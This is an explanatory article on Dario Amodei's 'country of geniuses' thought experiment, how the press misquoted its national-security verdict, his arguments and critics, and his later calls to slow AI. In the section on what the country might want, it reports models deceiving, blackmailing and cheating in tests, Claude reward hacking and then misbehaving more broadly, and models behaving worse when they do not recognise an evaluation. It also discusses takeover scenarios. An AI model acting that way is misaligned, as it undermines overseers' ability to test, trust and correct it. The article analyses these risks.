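# Amodei's "country of geniuses" as the gravest national security threat in a century

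## What Amodei wrote and how it has been quoted

The "country of geniuses" is a thought experiment about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set it out in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on his personal website on 26 January 2026. He asked readers to imagine advising a government after a nation of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, had suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. The people stand for copies of a future AI system. Amodei wrote that a competent official would probably call the situation the worst threat to national security in a century, and perhaps the worst ever. Several outlets then repeated that judgement but left out the official, the word "probably" or the imaginary country.

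### The author and the essay

Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. He later became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, left to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says he left because he feared OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough.

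Amodei's interest in AI and national security began before Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he recalled that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had measured how fairly simple algorithms improved when trained with more computation and data. Models then cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the group forecast that the improvement would continue up to models costing $10 billion. He said this was when they first realised that AI would probably have serious consequences for national security.

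The 2026 essay runs to 38 pages, according to Axios' column *Behind the Curtain*, whose writers saw it before publication, and 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, pointed out that most of the warnings were old. Amodei had spoken for years about bioweapons, loss of control, unemployment and concentrated power, and he repeated all of these warnings in the essay, sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines. The thought experiment comes near the beginning, and the remaining chapters cover the worries it raises.

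### Where the phrase comes from

Amodei coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" fifteen months before the passage, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what AI could do for health, poverty, peace and work if everything went right. He used it to summarize "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI (artificial general intelligence). He copied his definition of powerful AI into the 2026 essay almost unchanged.

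Amodei defines powerful AI as a model probably similar in form to today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can do jobs that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can then run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one, as people do. "Geniuses" refers to the model's intelligence, and "country" refers to the number of copies and their ability to collaborate.

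In 2024 Amodei used the "country of geniuses" mostly optimistically, to estimate how much faster research might go. He warned against expecting miracles, since even such a population would have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish. The geopolitical sense appeared a few months later, in a statement Anthropic released after the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The statement contained most of the 2026 scenario, except for the adviser. It compared the AI of the near future to "an entirely new state" of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, possibly in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

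### The passage

By January 2026 Amodei had turned the simile into a thought experiment. He calls it the best way "to get a handle on the risks of AI" and asks readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has, say, 50 million people, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This is a higher bar than his definition, which covers most relevant fields and does not mention statesmen. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

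Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser to a major state, responsible for assessing and responding to the situation. Finally, he adds that AI systems run much faster than people, so the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes.

What should the adviser worry about? Amodei offers five headings, each with a question or two under it:

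1. **Autonomy risks:** what does the country want, and could it dominate the world by force?
2. **Misuse for destruction:** if its people obey orders like mercenaries, could terrorists put some of them to work?
3. **Misuse for seizing power:** what if a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it?
4. **Economic disruption:** could it cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth merely by trading peacefully?
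5. **Indirect effects:** could the sheer pace of change that it sets off destabilise societies?

Amodei treats only the first three as security threats. The fourth assumes that the country poses none of those threats.

Reporters picked up the next sentence, which has two parts. Amodei first says in his own voice that the situation is clearly dangerous. He then imagines a competent national security official's report to a head of state, which he says would "probably" describe the situation as the "single most serious national security threat" that "we've faced in a century, possibly ever."

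The speaker in this sentence is imaginary and works for a particular government, so "we" most naturally means that state. "Probably" qualifies Amodei's guess about what such a person would write, while "possibly" qualifies only "ever". The whole statement also depends on the country having appeared. It had not appeared by January 2026, when Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

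Amodei attributes the verdict to an official, but that qualification matters little because he plainly agrees with the verdict. He goes on to say that the best minds of civilisation should be working on the problem and that it would be absurd to shrug it off. It is fair to report that he thinks such a country would be the gravest threat in a century, but reporting that he thinks AI *is* the gravest threat changes his claim by dropping the condition that such a country exists.

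### What the passage was for, and the caveats around it

Amodei complained that many US policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI posed any risks at all. In a footnote, he made an exception for the general public, which he thought was worried, though partly about the wrong things. He described the essay as an attempt, "possibly a futile one", to "jolt people awake".

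Before presenting the thought experiment, Amodei rejects "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a wider habit of treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He argues that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language from religion or science fiction, and provoked a backlash. He asks for limited rules while evidence accumulates. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for slower gains in AI capability.

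Another caveat is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei says that nothing in it should convey "certainty or even likelihood", and the first reason he gives that he could be wrong is that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines. Yet a few paragraphs later he assumes "a very strong chance" that powerful AI arrives within the next few years. The passage about the country of geniuses is phrased as a hypothetical throughout, but the most natural reading is that he expects something like it to appear, admits that he may be mistaken, and is less sure which of the harms would follow.

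The last caveat comes directly after the passage. Amodei writes that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and that he would even say "our odds are good".

### How the line was reported

Axios stayed closest to the text. Its column kept the literal country, the 50 million people, the official and the "probably", but used an ellipsis to cut the admission that the analogy is imperfect, the adviser's job, the tenfold speed and all five questions. In the essay, the verdict comes after a list of things that could go wrong, but in the shortened version it comes straight after the headcount, as if a large population of clever people were a threat in itself. Axios also put the quotation in a list of Amodei's "specific warnings", next to his forecast about white-collar jobs, where a reader could easily mistake the supposition for another prediction.

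The business site Quartz, which counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses" in the essay, kept the imagined report. It wrote that "a serious briefing might call it" the most serious threat in a century, and "might" is if anything more cautious than Amodei's "probably". But "it" here refers to powerful AI, which the same sentence describes as perhaps one or two years away. The sentence omits the literal country, which showed that the official was reacting to a scenario.

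SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) made the same substitution and also left out the official. Its reporter wrote that Amodei was unsure when the technology would arrive, then described him as "calling it possibly" the single most serious threat, followed by the rest of the quotation. Amodei's "probably" was about what an official would say of a country that had already appeared, whereas "possibly" makes him sound unsure how to rank a technology.

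Fortune published two articles on 27 January. The one that dealt with this passage, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), altered it most in the headline, which included the claim that "every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei did not claim this. He wrote in his definition that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, and that clusters of the necessary size should exist by about 2027. The figure of 50 million comes from his thought experiment. The headline combined the two, added "every" and replaced "suppose" with "will".

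The article under the headline is more careful, describing powerful AI that "may pose" the threat, but it also omits the official. It changes "we" to humanity, although a national security threat is normally one to a country. Quiroz-Gutierrez also remarked that Amodei had not explained which threat of a century ago he had in mind. But "in a century" refers to a span of time, as in "the worst flood in a century", and Amodei was not alluding to any event of the 1920s. The article left out the words "possibly ever", which would have made that plain.

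The AI newsletter Natural 20 misquoted Amodei in its issue *Anthropic CEO Calls AI "Single Most Serious National Security Threat"*. One item put the words "The Single Most Serious National Security Threat We've Ever Faced" in quotation marks and credited them to Anthropic's founder. This version drops "in a century" and changes "possibly ever" to "ever". It also leaves out the official, the "probably" and the "country of geniuses", so Amodei's guess about what an adviser would say in an imagined emergency reads as his own unqualified claim about the present.

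Loose reporting of the date also made the premise seem certain. Kahn, otherwise a careful reader, reported in Fortune that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Amodei had expressly declined to say that, and gave the timetable "a decent chance". Readers who believe that the arrival is certain will no longer treat the official's verdict as conditional, even if a journalist has quoted it accurately.

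Desmarais (2026) left the line out of *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says*, a Euronews article about the essay. The article focused on surveillance, autocracy and chip exports, noted that Amodei stopped short of calling disaster inevitable, and ended with his remark about good odds.

Amodei has since revised his description of the country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, it has 100 million geniuses, and he assigns them in blocks of ten million to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He still introduces the idea with an "if", but this version has no official assessing the geniuses. Amodei now treats them as a resource that one nation might have and another lack, and he compares the mismatch to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

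## Amodei's argument for the verdict

National security advisers judge a foreign power by its ability to do harm and its motive for doing so, and they worry most when it has both. Amodei's questions about security follow this pattern, though he does not set out his argument in exactly these terms and uses the phrase "motive and ability" when he discusses terrorism. He argues that the country of geniuses would have ample ability and could acquire a dangerous motive in several different ways.

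### What the country could do

Amodei expects the country of geniuses to divide its people among software, cyber operations, research on physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. He writes that if it chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or through influence. His main argument is that people feared Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, so they should fear the same of a country whose inhabitants are much smarter.

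In making the comparison, Amodei assumes that intelligence turns into power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also had armies, territory and heavy industry, which a country made of software lacks. He is more persuasive later in the essay, when he describes the tools the country could supply. Drones have already changed the war in Ukraine, and China already uses AI surveillance against its Uyghur population. Powerful AI would improve both tools and let far fewer people run them. He also lists personalised propaganda and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck", which are more speculative.

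### What it might want

The adviser also has to find out who directs the country. It might follow aims of its own, take orders from anyone who pays, or belong to a single government or company.

Amodei rejects two confident views about whether AI could develop aims of its own. Some people hold that AI trained to obey cannot turn on its makers, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner could. He answers that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. Others hold that training makes power-seeking inevitable, because a model that learns to pursue many goals will find that power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei thinks they mistake a neat theory for proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they train on.

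Amodei's own claim is more modest and harder to refute. He argues that training produces strange behaviour that developers do not foresee, and that some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or act as if the world were a video game in which it had to eliminate the other players. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had taken on the role of a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating.

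Critics object that experiments of this kind entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. He also doubts that testing before release would show whether a model is dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it no longer recognised an evaluation. An adviser therefore cannot infer the country's intentions from its good conduct under inspection. But Amodei does not claim that the country is probably hostile, and he calls the danger "far from a certainty".

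Amodei also considers the case where the geniuses do whatever their customers ask. He argues that society has been safer than it looks because the people able to cause mass death rarely want to. They tend to have long training, steady habits and careers to lose. Geniuses for hire would give the same ability to people who want to kill but lack the skill. He worries most about biology, where an attack spreads by itself and defenders must organise whole populations. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may prefer other kinds of violence. He would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of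 potential attackers. The number of geniuses hardly matters to this part of the argument, since a terrorist might need to hire only one.

Amodei worries more about a country of geniuses with a single owner. Autocrats have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could replace them. An owner could also use the country of geniuses against other states, a conflict Amodei compares to a war between humans and mice. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying owner, because China combines advanced AI with autocracy and high-tech surveillance. He then lists, in order, democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic states that host large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own.

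The argument is strongest when these cases are considered together, because solving one problem tends to create another. Obedient geniuses would not pursue their own aims, but terrorists could use them. Giving one owner control would keep terrorists out, but that owner would then have all of the geniuses' power. The adviser could relax only if the geniuses were obedient, unavailable to criminals and answerable to an owner whom other people could restrain, and the scenario guarantees none of this.

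### Why a peaceful country could still cause trouble

Even if the geniuses only traded with the rest of the world, Amodei thinks many people might be left without work while the economy grew by 10–20% a year. Farm machinery displaced most of the workforce, but farmers could move to factories because the machines did only one kind of work. AI covers most kinds of mental work, so it could learn the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. Developers also find its weaknesses and train them away, often within months. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

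Economists typically reply that, by the law of comparative advantage, people can still trade by specialising in what they do least badly, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with people could exceed the gain from trading with them. People might still find work, but at very low wages.

He also worries about who would get the money. He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied the same work at a fifth of the cost and won a quarter of the market would earn $60 trillion × 0.2 × 0.25, or $3 trillion a year. Ordinary citizens have leverage over governments partly because the economy needs their work, and they could lose that leverage. Both concerns give a government reason to worry about the country of geniuses, but the official's verdict does not depend on them.

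### Objections and replies

Amodei says the best objection to the idea that the geniuses could take over is that they have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, design new machines, and persuade or pay people to act for them. People already carry out instructions from employers they have never met. His reply is good for cyberattacks and political influence but weaker for military conquest, since factories take time to build. Amodei also concedes in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may slow the model down.

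Another objection is that nuclear weapons would deter any conqueror. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find hidden submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. An attacker might also rely on surveillance and propaganda, so that no single moment clearly called for a nuclear response, or gamble that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to ignore the possibility. This shows that an adviser should not count on deterrence, but not that deterrence would fail. He also does not consider the most direct threat a state could make, which is to destroy the datacenter.

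Amodei doubts that other AI systems could keep the dangerous ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault could appear in many of them at once. All the systems might even derive from a few base models. Where attack is easier than defence, a small number of bad copies could also do great damage before the good ones stopped them.

Amodei also argues that countermeasures, such as a state's own drones and better cyberdefence, would work only if the defender had comparable AI. The leader in AI might pull further ahead through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. A stable balance of power would still worry him, because each power could use its AI to repress its own people.

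### The size and speed of the country

The figures in the essay do not fit together very well. Amodei defines the "country of geniuses" as millions of instances (running copies of the model) working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but in the national security passage he describes 50 million people working at ten times human speed. Just before the tenfold figure, he says that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans". He introduces the 50 million with "say" and does not explain how he arrived at it.

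Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the years of human thinking the country would do in one calendar year, a simple measure for comparing the versions.

| Version | Copies | Speed | Person-years of thinking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, low end | 1 million | 10× | 10 million |
| Definition, high end (taking "millions" as 5 million) | 5 million | 100× | 500 million |
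| The passage | 50 million | 10× | 500 million |
| The passage, taking "hundreds" as 200 | 50 million | 200× | 10 billion |
| June 2026 essay, at the same tenfold speed | 100 million | 10× | 1 billion |

The passage's own figures give 500 million person-years, slightly more than the population of the European Union lives through in a year. The total in the highest row is a thousand times that in the lowest. None of the totals accounts for copies not needing sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so measuring in working years would multiply each total by about four, unless the speed figure already includes the extra hours.

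Amodei links only the smaller population figure to hardware, the training clusters he expects by about 2027. If one cluster ran 5 million copies, 50 million copies would need ten clusters, so the country would occupy several datacenters and perhaps belong to several companies.

The totals also overstate what the country could achieve. Extra copies help only when people can divide the work, and many problems have steps that must be done in order. Higher speed helps with those, at least until the next step requires a laboratory experiment or a factory. Speed may matter more than headcount to an adviser, because a government that took a month to agree on its response would give the country the equivalent of ten months to think. The argument does not depend on the full 50 million people, since no government has even five million staff more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

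### Would it be the worst threat in a century?

Amodei mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union only to show that people have feared world domination before. He does not rank them against the country of geniuses, but his assumptions almost directly imply that the geniuses would be more capable than either. Germany conquered most of continental Europe, but an alliance with more people and more industry defeated it. The Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities within an hour, but the United States could have done the same in return. The geniuses would outthink any alliance, and Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter them.

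Germany is the stronger candidate for gravest threat if the test is intent. Its aims were plain by 1939, and the war that followed killed tens of millions of people. Amodei says only that the geniuses might turn hostile or come under the control of people who would misuse them. An uncertain threat can still be graver than an actual one if it is large enough. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is in the range of estimates for the Second World War. But a takeover might not kill everyone, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

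The Cold War nuclear standoff is the hardest comparison for this verdict, because it also threatened hundreds of millions of lives and lasted for decades. If Amodei is right that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat from AI would include the threat of nuclear war, and the official would have good grounds for "possibly ever". If deterrence held, the Cold War would be a strong candidate for the gravest threat.

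The answer also depends on which state the adviser serves. Germany overran Poland and France within weeks, and a Polish or French adviser might hesitate to rank any threat above that. The United States never faced a comparable risk of occupation, so an American adviser could accept the verdict more easily.

### What he wanted done in January 2026

Kahn thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wanted companies to train models more reliably, study their inner workings, and publish the problems they found. He proposed that governments start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Stricter rules could follow if evidence of danger grew, and he thought the time for a law on biological weapons might be close. Anthropic already ran filters to block the use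 of its models for such weapons, and these accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of operating some models.

Amodei emphasized export controls most, calling refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools "perhaps the most important single action we can take". China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expected powerful AI to arrive within that time. He compared selling the chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

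Amodei also wanted democracies to use AI for defence and intelligence, within limits. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and asked for great caution with fully autonomous weapons, because a handful of people might command a drone army. This policy does not remove the danger he described, because the democracies' AI systems could fail too if similar training makes systems fail in similar ways. He also acknowledged that staying ahead of autocracies conflicts with taking time over safety.

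Amodei called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, because if one company refused to build it, others soon would, and authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped. He thought a slight slowdown was possible, because export controls would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully.

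### How his position changed

Amodei still opposes a halt, but over several months he came to think companies must slow down. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company did not yet call for using that option. It said a pause would need a way to verify that everyone had stopped, as in nuclear treaties, and warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported.

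Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He had concluded from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, that the risks had arrived. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. He had previously urged caution about fully autonomous weapons, and now called for a ban on their domestic use.

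In that essay, Amodei compared the AI of June 2026 to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He thought the most powerful systems might later, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. He thought governments might then need tougher measures, but advised against adopting them in advance.

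On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. But he argued that they now had plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He again said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), which came out the next day.

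Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) pointed out that this commitment did not require Anthropic to slow its own training.

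In January Amodei had said that clearer evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, so part of the change follows a condition he had set himself. But he had rejected slowing down as unworkable, and evidence of danger does not make it more workable. The evaluators would partly address this, since they could check whether companies keep their promises. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also endorsed pacing and promised to admit evaluators, which weakens the claim that rivals would carry on. Neither the evaluators nor Altman's response shows that China would comply.

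On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, but he now wants the United States to work with China on AI safety. He has supported export controls throughout.

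## Critics who accept the scenario but reject his conclusions

Many of Amodei's critics agree that a country of geniuses would be extremely dangerous but object to his conclusions. Some think he understates the danger and proposes far too little. Others argue that if he is right, no private company should control the technology, or that the race with China he supports would make a catastrophe more likely.

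### The country would improve itself

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's essay good in many respects and answers its five questions. He thinks the country could obviously take over, and would probably end up in control even if it did not try. He suspects that Amodei wrote of "a fairly good shot" to avoid sounding weird. He also thinks that terrorists would be a real problem, and that if the country could take over the world, so could anyone who controlled it.

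Mowshowitz sees much more danger in peaceful trade than Amodei does. Amodei worries that a few people would end up with most of the wealth, while Mowshowitz worries more that the AI systems would, along with the influence wealth brings, so that their taking part in the economy would amount to a takeover. (He is less sure about sudden mass unemployment, which might need further inventions first.) If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei was wrong to treat the fourth heading as separate from the security threats, and an adviser who looked only for signs of hostility would miss the danger.

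Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Amodei "buries the lede". He argues that a nation of geniuses in a datacenter would immediately start building better AI, solve robotics, get more out of its chips and enter full recursive self-improvement. Asking how it would behave over several years is therefore mostly the wrong question, because the point of no return would already have passed. Mowshowitz endorses a similar criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says Amodei considers AI up to the level of geniuses and then implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops. That is a fair criticism of the passage about the country, whose population, ability and speed never change, but a little unfair to the whole essay, since Amodei does say that self-improvement could let the leader in AI pull further ahead.

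Mowshowitz nonetheless thought the country of geniuses would arrive later than Amodei expected. He put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 between 1% and 10%, which he thought was enough to justify preparing. A later arrival would give governments more time, but the country would be no less dangerous once it came.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, argued over the size of the country. One commenter thought humanity could plausibly cope with 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed, but would be "a rounding error" beside 50 trillion supergeniuses in the asteroid belt at 10,000 times human speed. The larger population would do a billion times as much thinking. The commenter found it suspicious that people would have to confront the problem at exactly the scale of a country, rather than earlier, before AI threatened civilisation, or later,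 when it was far too late.

Another commenter replied that a stage much like Amodei's would come before trillions of supergeniuses, and that his numbers roughly follow from existing plans. If people cannot deal with the country of geniuses, it doesn't matter whether they could have dealt with what came after. A third commenter doubted that there would ever be trillions and pointed to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario in which about 400,000 copies running at 79 times human speed do the decisive work. Those copies do about 32 million person-years of thinking a year, a sixteenth of the total in Amodei's passage, so the crisis could come before the population reaches 50 million.

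The exchange gives a good reason to plan for a country of geniuses, but it doesn't settle how long the country would stay that size. The commenter who defended Amodei's numbers conceded that a single self-improving system might skip the country stage. Another guessed that Amodei expects gains in intelligence to meet steeply diminishing returns, and a chip shortage to limit the population to tens of millions at most. On that view a government would have some time to respond, but if Mowshowitz is right, it would have to do nearly everything beforehand.

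### What the country would want

Amodei's treatment of the pessimists also annoyed Mowshowitz, who called part of it "a clear strawman". Amodei had written that they assume an AI obsessed with one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, answered that the number of goals is irrelevant. He and others used the example of a machine that wanted only paperclips because a single goal makes the reasoning easier to explain. A superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things, he argued, would have the same reasons to gather power.

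This corrects Amodei's account of the pessimists, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. A LessWrong commenter defended him by distinguishing incentives from motives. The commenter argued that a programming system might recognise that conquering the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, yet still spend all its effort on the code because training had shaped it to think that way. The commenter's opponent replied that even if one developer built a powerful system with no drive towards power, someone else could probably build a stronger one with that drive. This reply shifts the argument from the nature of AI to competition between developers, where Amodei and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz considers Amodei's modest claim, that such systems *could* get out of control, too obvious to need defending.

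### Remedies that do not match the verdict

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that a head of state who had just been told of the worst threat in a century would presumably do more than require companies to publish their safety tests. He accepts transparency laws as a place to start and agrees with Amodei about export controls. But he objects that Amodei ruled out stopping or substantially slowing the technology and saw only a path to "a slight moderation". Amodei did not even propose building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Greenblatt, Oliver Habryka and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also think the risk of an AI takeover is high, made related criticisms, and Mowshowitz broadly agreed with them.

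He also thinks the vocabulary is too weak for an essay meant to jolt people awake. "Autonomy risks" sounds civilised, and a reader who would rather not listen can pass over it more easily than "AI takeover" or "everyone dies".

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that Anthropic's standard of proof had changed. In 2023 the company wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so people should assume they could be in one until they had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei made "much more significant action" depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. This shifts the burden of proof from developers, who had to show that AI is safe, to their critics, who must now show that it is dangerous. Stewart also thought it inconsistent to predict superhuman minds within years and suggest there is time to align them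 by trial and error.

Amodei anticipated some of this criticism. He argued that government measures should be as "surgical" as possible because they can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He wrote that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash" in practice.

Mowshowitz accepts that overreach has costs. He thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake, and that several proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. But he blames the backlash mainly on companies and investors with money at stake, and on people who took each year without a disaster as proof that the warnings were overblown. He also says Anthropic used the argument for surgical measures against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he thought was already remarkably surgical.

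Timing is a better defence of the mismatch than backlash. Amodei's verdict is about a world in which the country already exists, while his remedies were for January 2026, when it did not. A government may reasonably do less about a possible threat than about an existing one. But this defence holds only if the evidence arrives well before the country does, and there may be very little time between the two if the country then improves itself within months, as Mowshowitz expects. Amodei's later call for companies to slow down brought him closer to his critics on this point.

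### If the verdict is right, should the state take control?

The next criticism arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to label the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence contracts.

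The dispute is still in the courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Lin's ruling also remained in effect. The two cases rest on different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because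 it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used the quarrel to turn Amodei's warnings against him. His article *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in early March, starts from the premise that international law is only as strong as whoever can enforce it. Nuclear weapons change who can enforce it, since the United States could bomb Iran but could not safely bomb North Korea. Amodei had said at Davos in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asks what would follow if the comparison were literally true. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it.

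Thompson therefore thinks that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He also agrees with a more familiar argument from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders and not executives should regulate the military. But his own argument doesn't depend on democracy, because he thinks no state that could prevent an independent power on its territory would tolerate one.

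Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, reached the same conclusion a few days later in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force because it cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If advanced AI will be at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, a company that insists on full control of it is asking for a private nuclear arsenal. Smith writes that if Anthropic alone built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. Smith sees only two choices, submitting to the state or trying to overthrow it, and recommends submitting.

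Smith also asks why anyone can use AI agents without a licence. He quotes Amodei's essay on biological weapons but thinks it doesn't go far enough, because Amodei imagined a chatbot that instructs a terrorist, whereas an agent might carry out much of the attack itself. This overlooks the passage in which the geniuses are mercenaries who do the work. Smith accepts that society tolerates some dangerous machines, such as cars, for their economic value, but he suspects that governments have left agents unregulated mainly because nobody has yet used one in a major attack.

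Neither writer relies on the official's verdict. Thompson builds on the Davos remark, and Smith on Thompson's argument and the AI industry's general expectations. Amodei made the remark to oppose selling chips to a rival state, and the comparison may not apply to a company's contract with its own government. The passage containing the official's verdict would have supported their arguments better, because one of its five questions is what would happen if a "rogue corporate actor" controlled the country, and an adviser who took that seriously would have to investigate Anthropic. Amodei puts AI companies last in his own list of worrying owners, which Mowshowitz called "curious".

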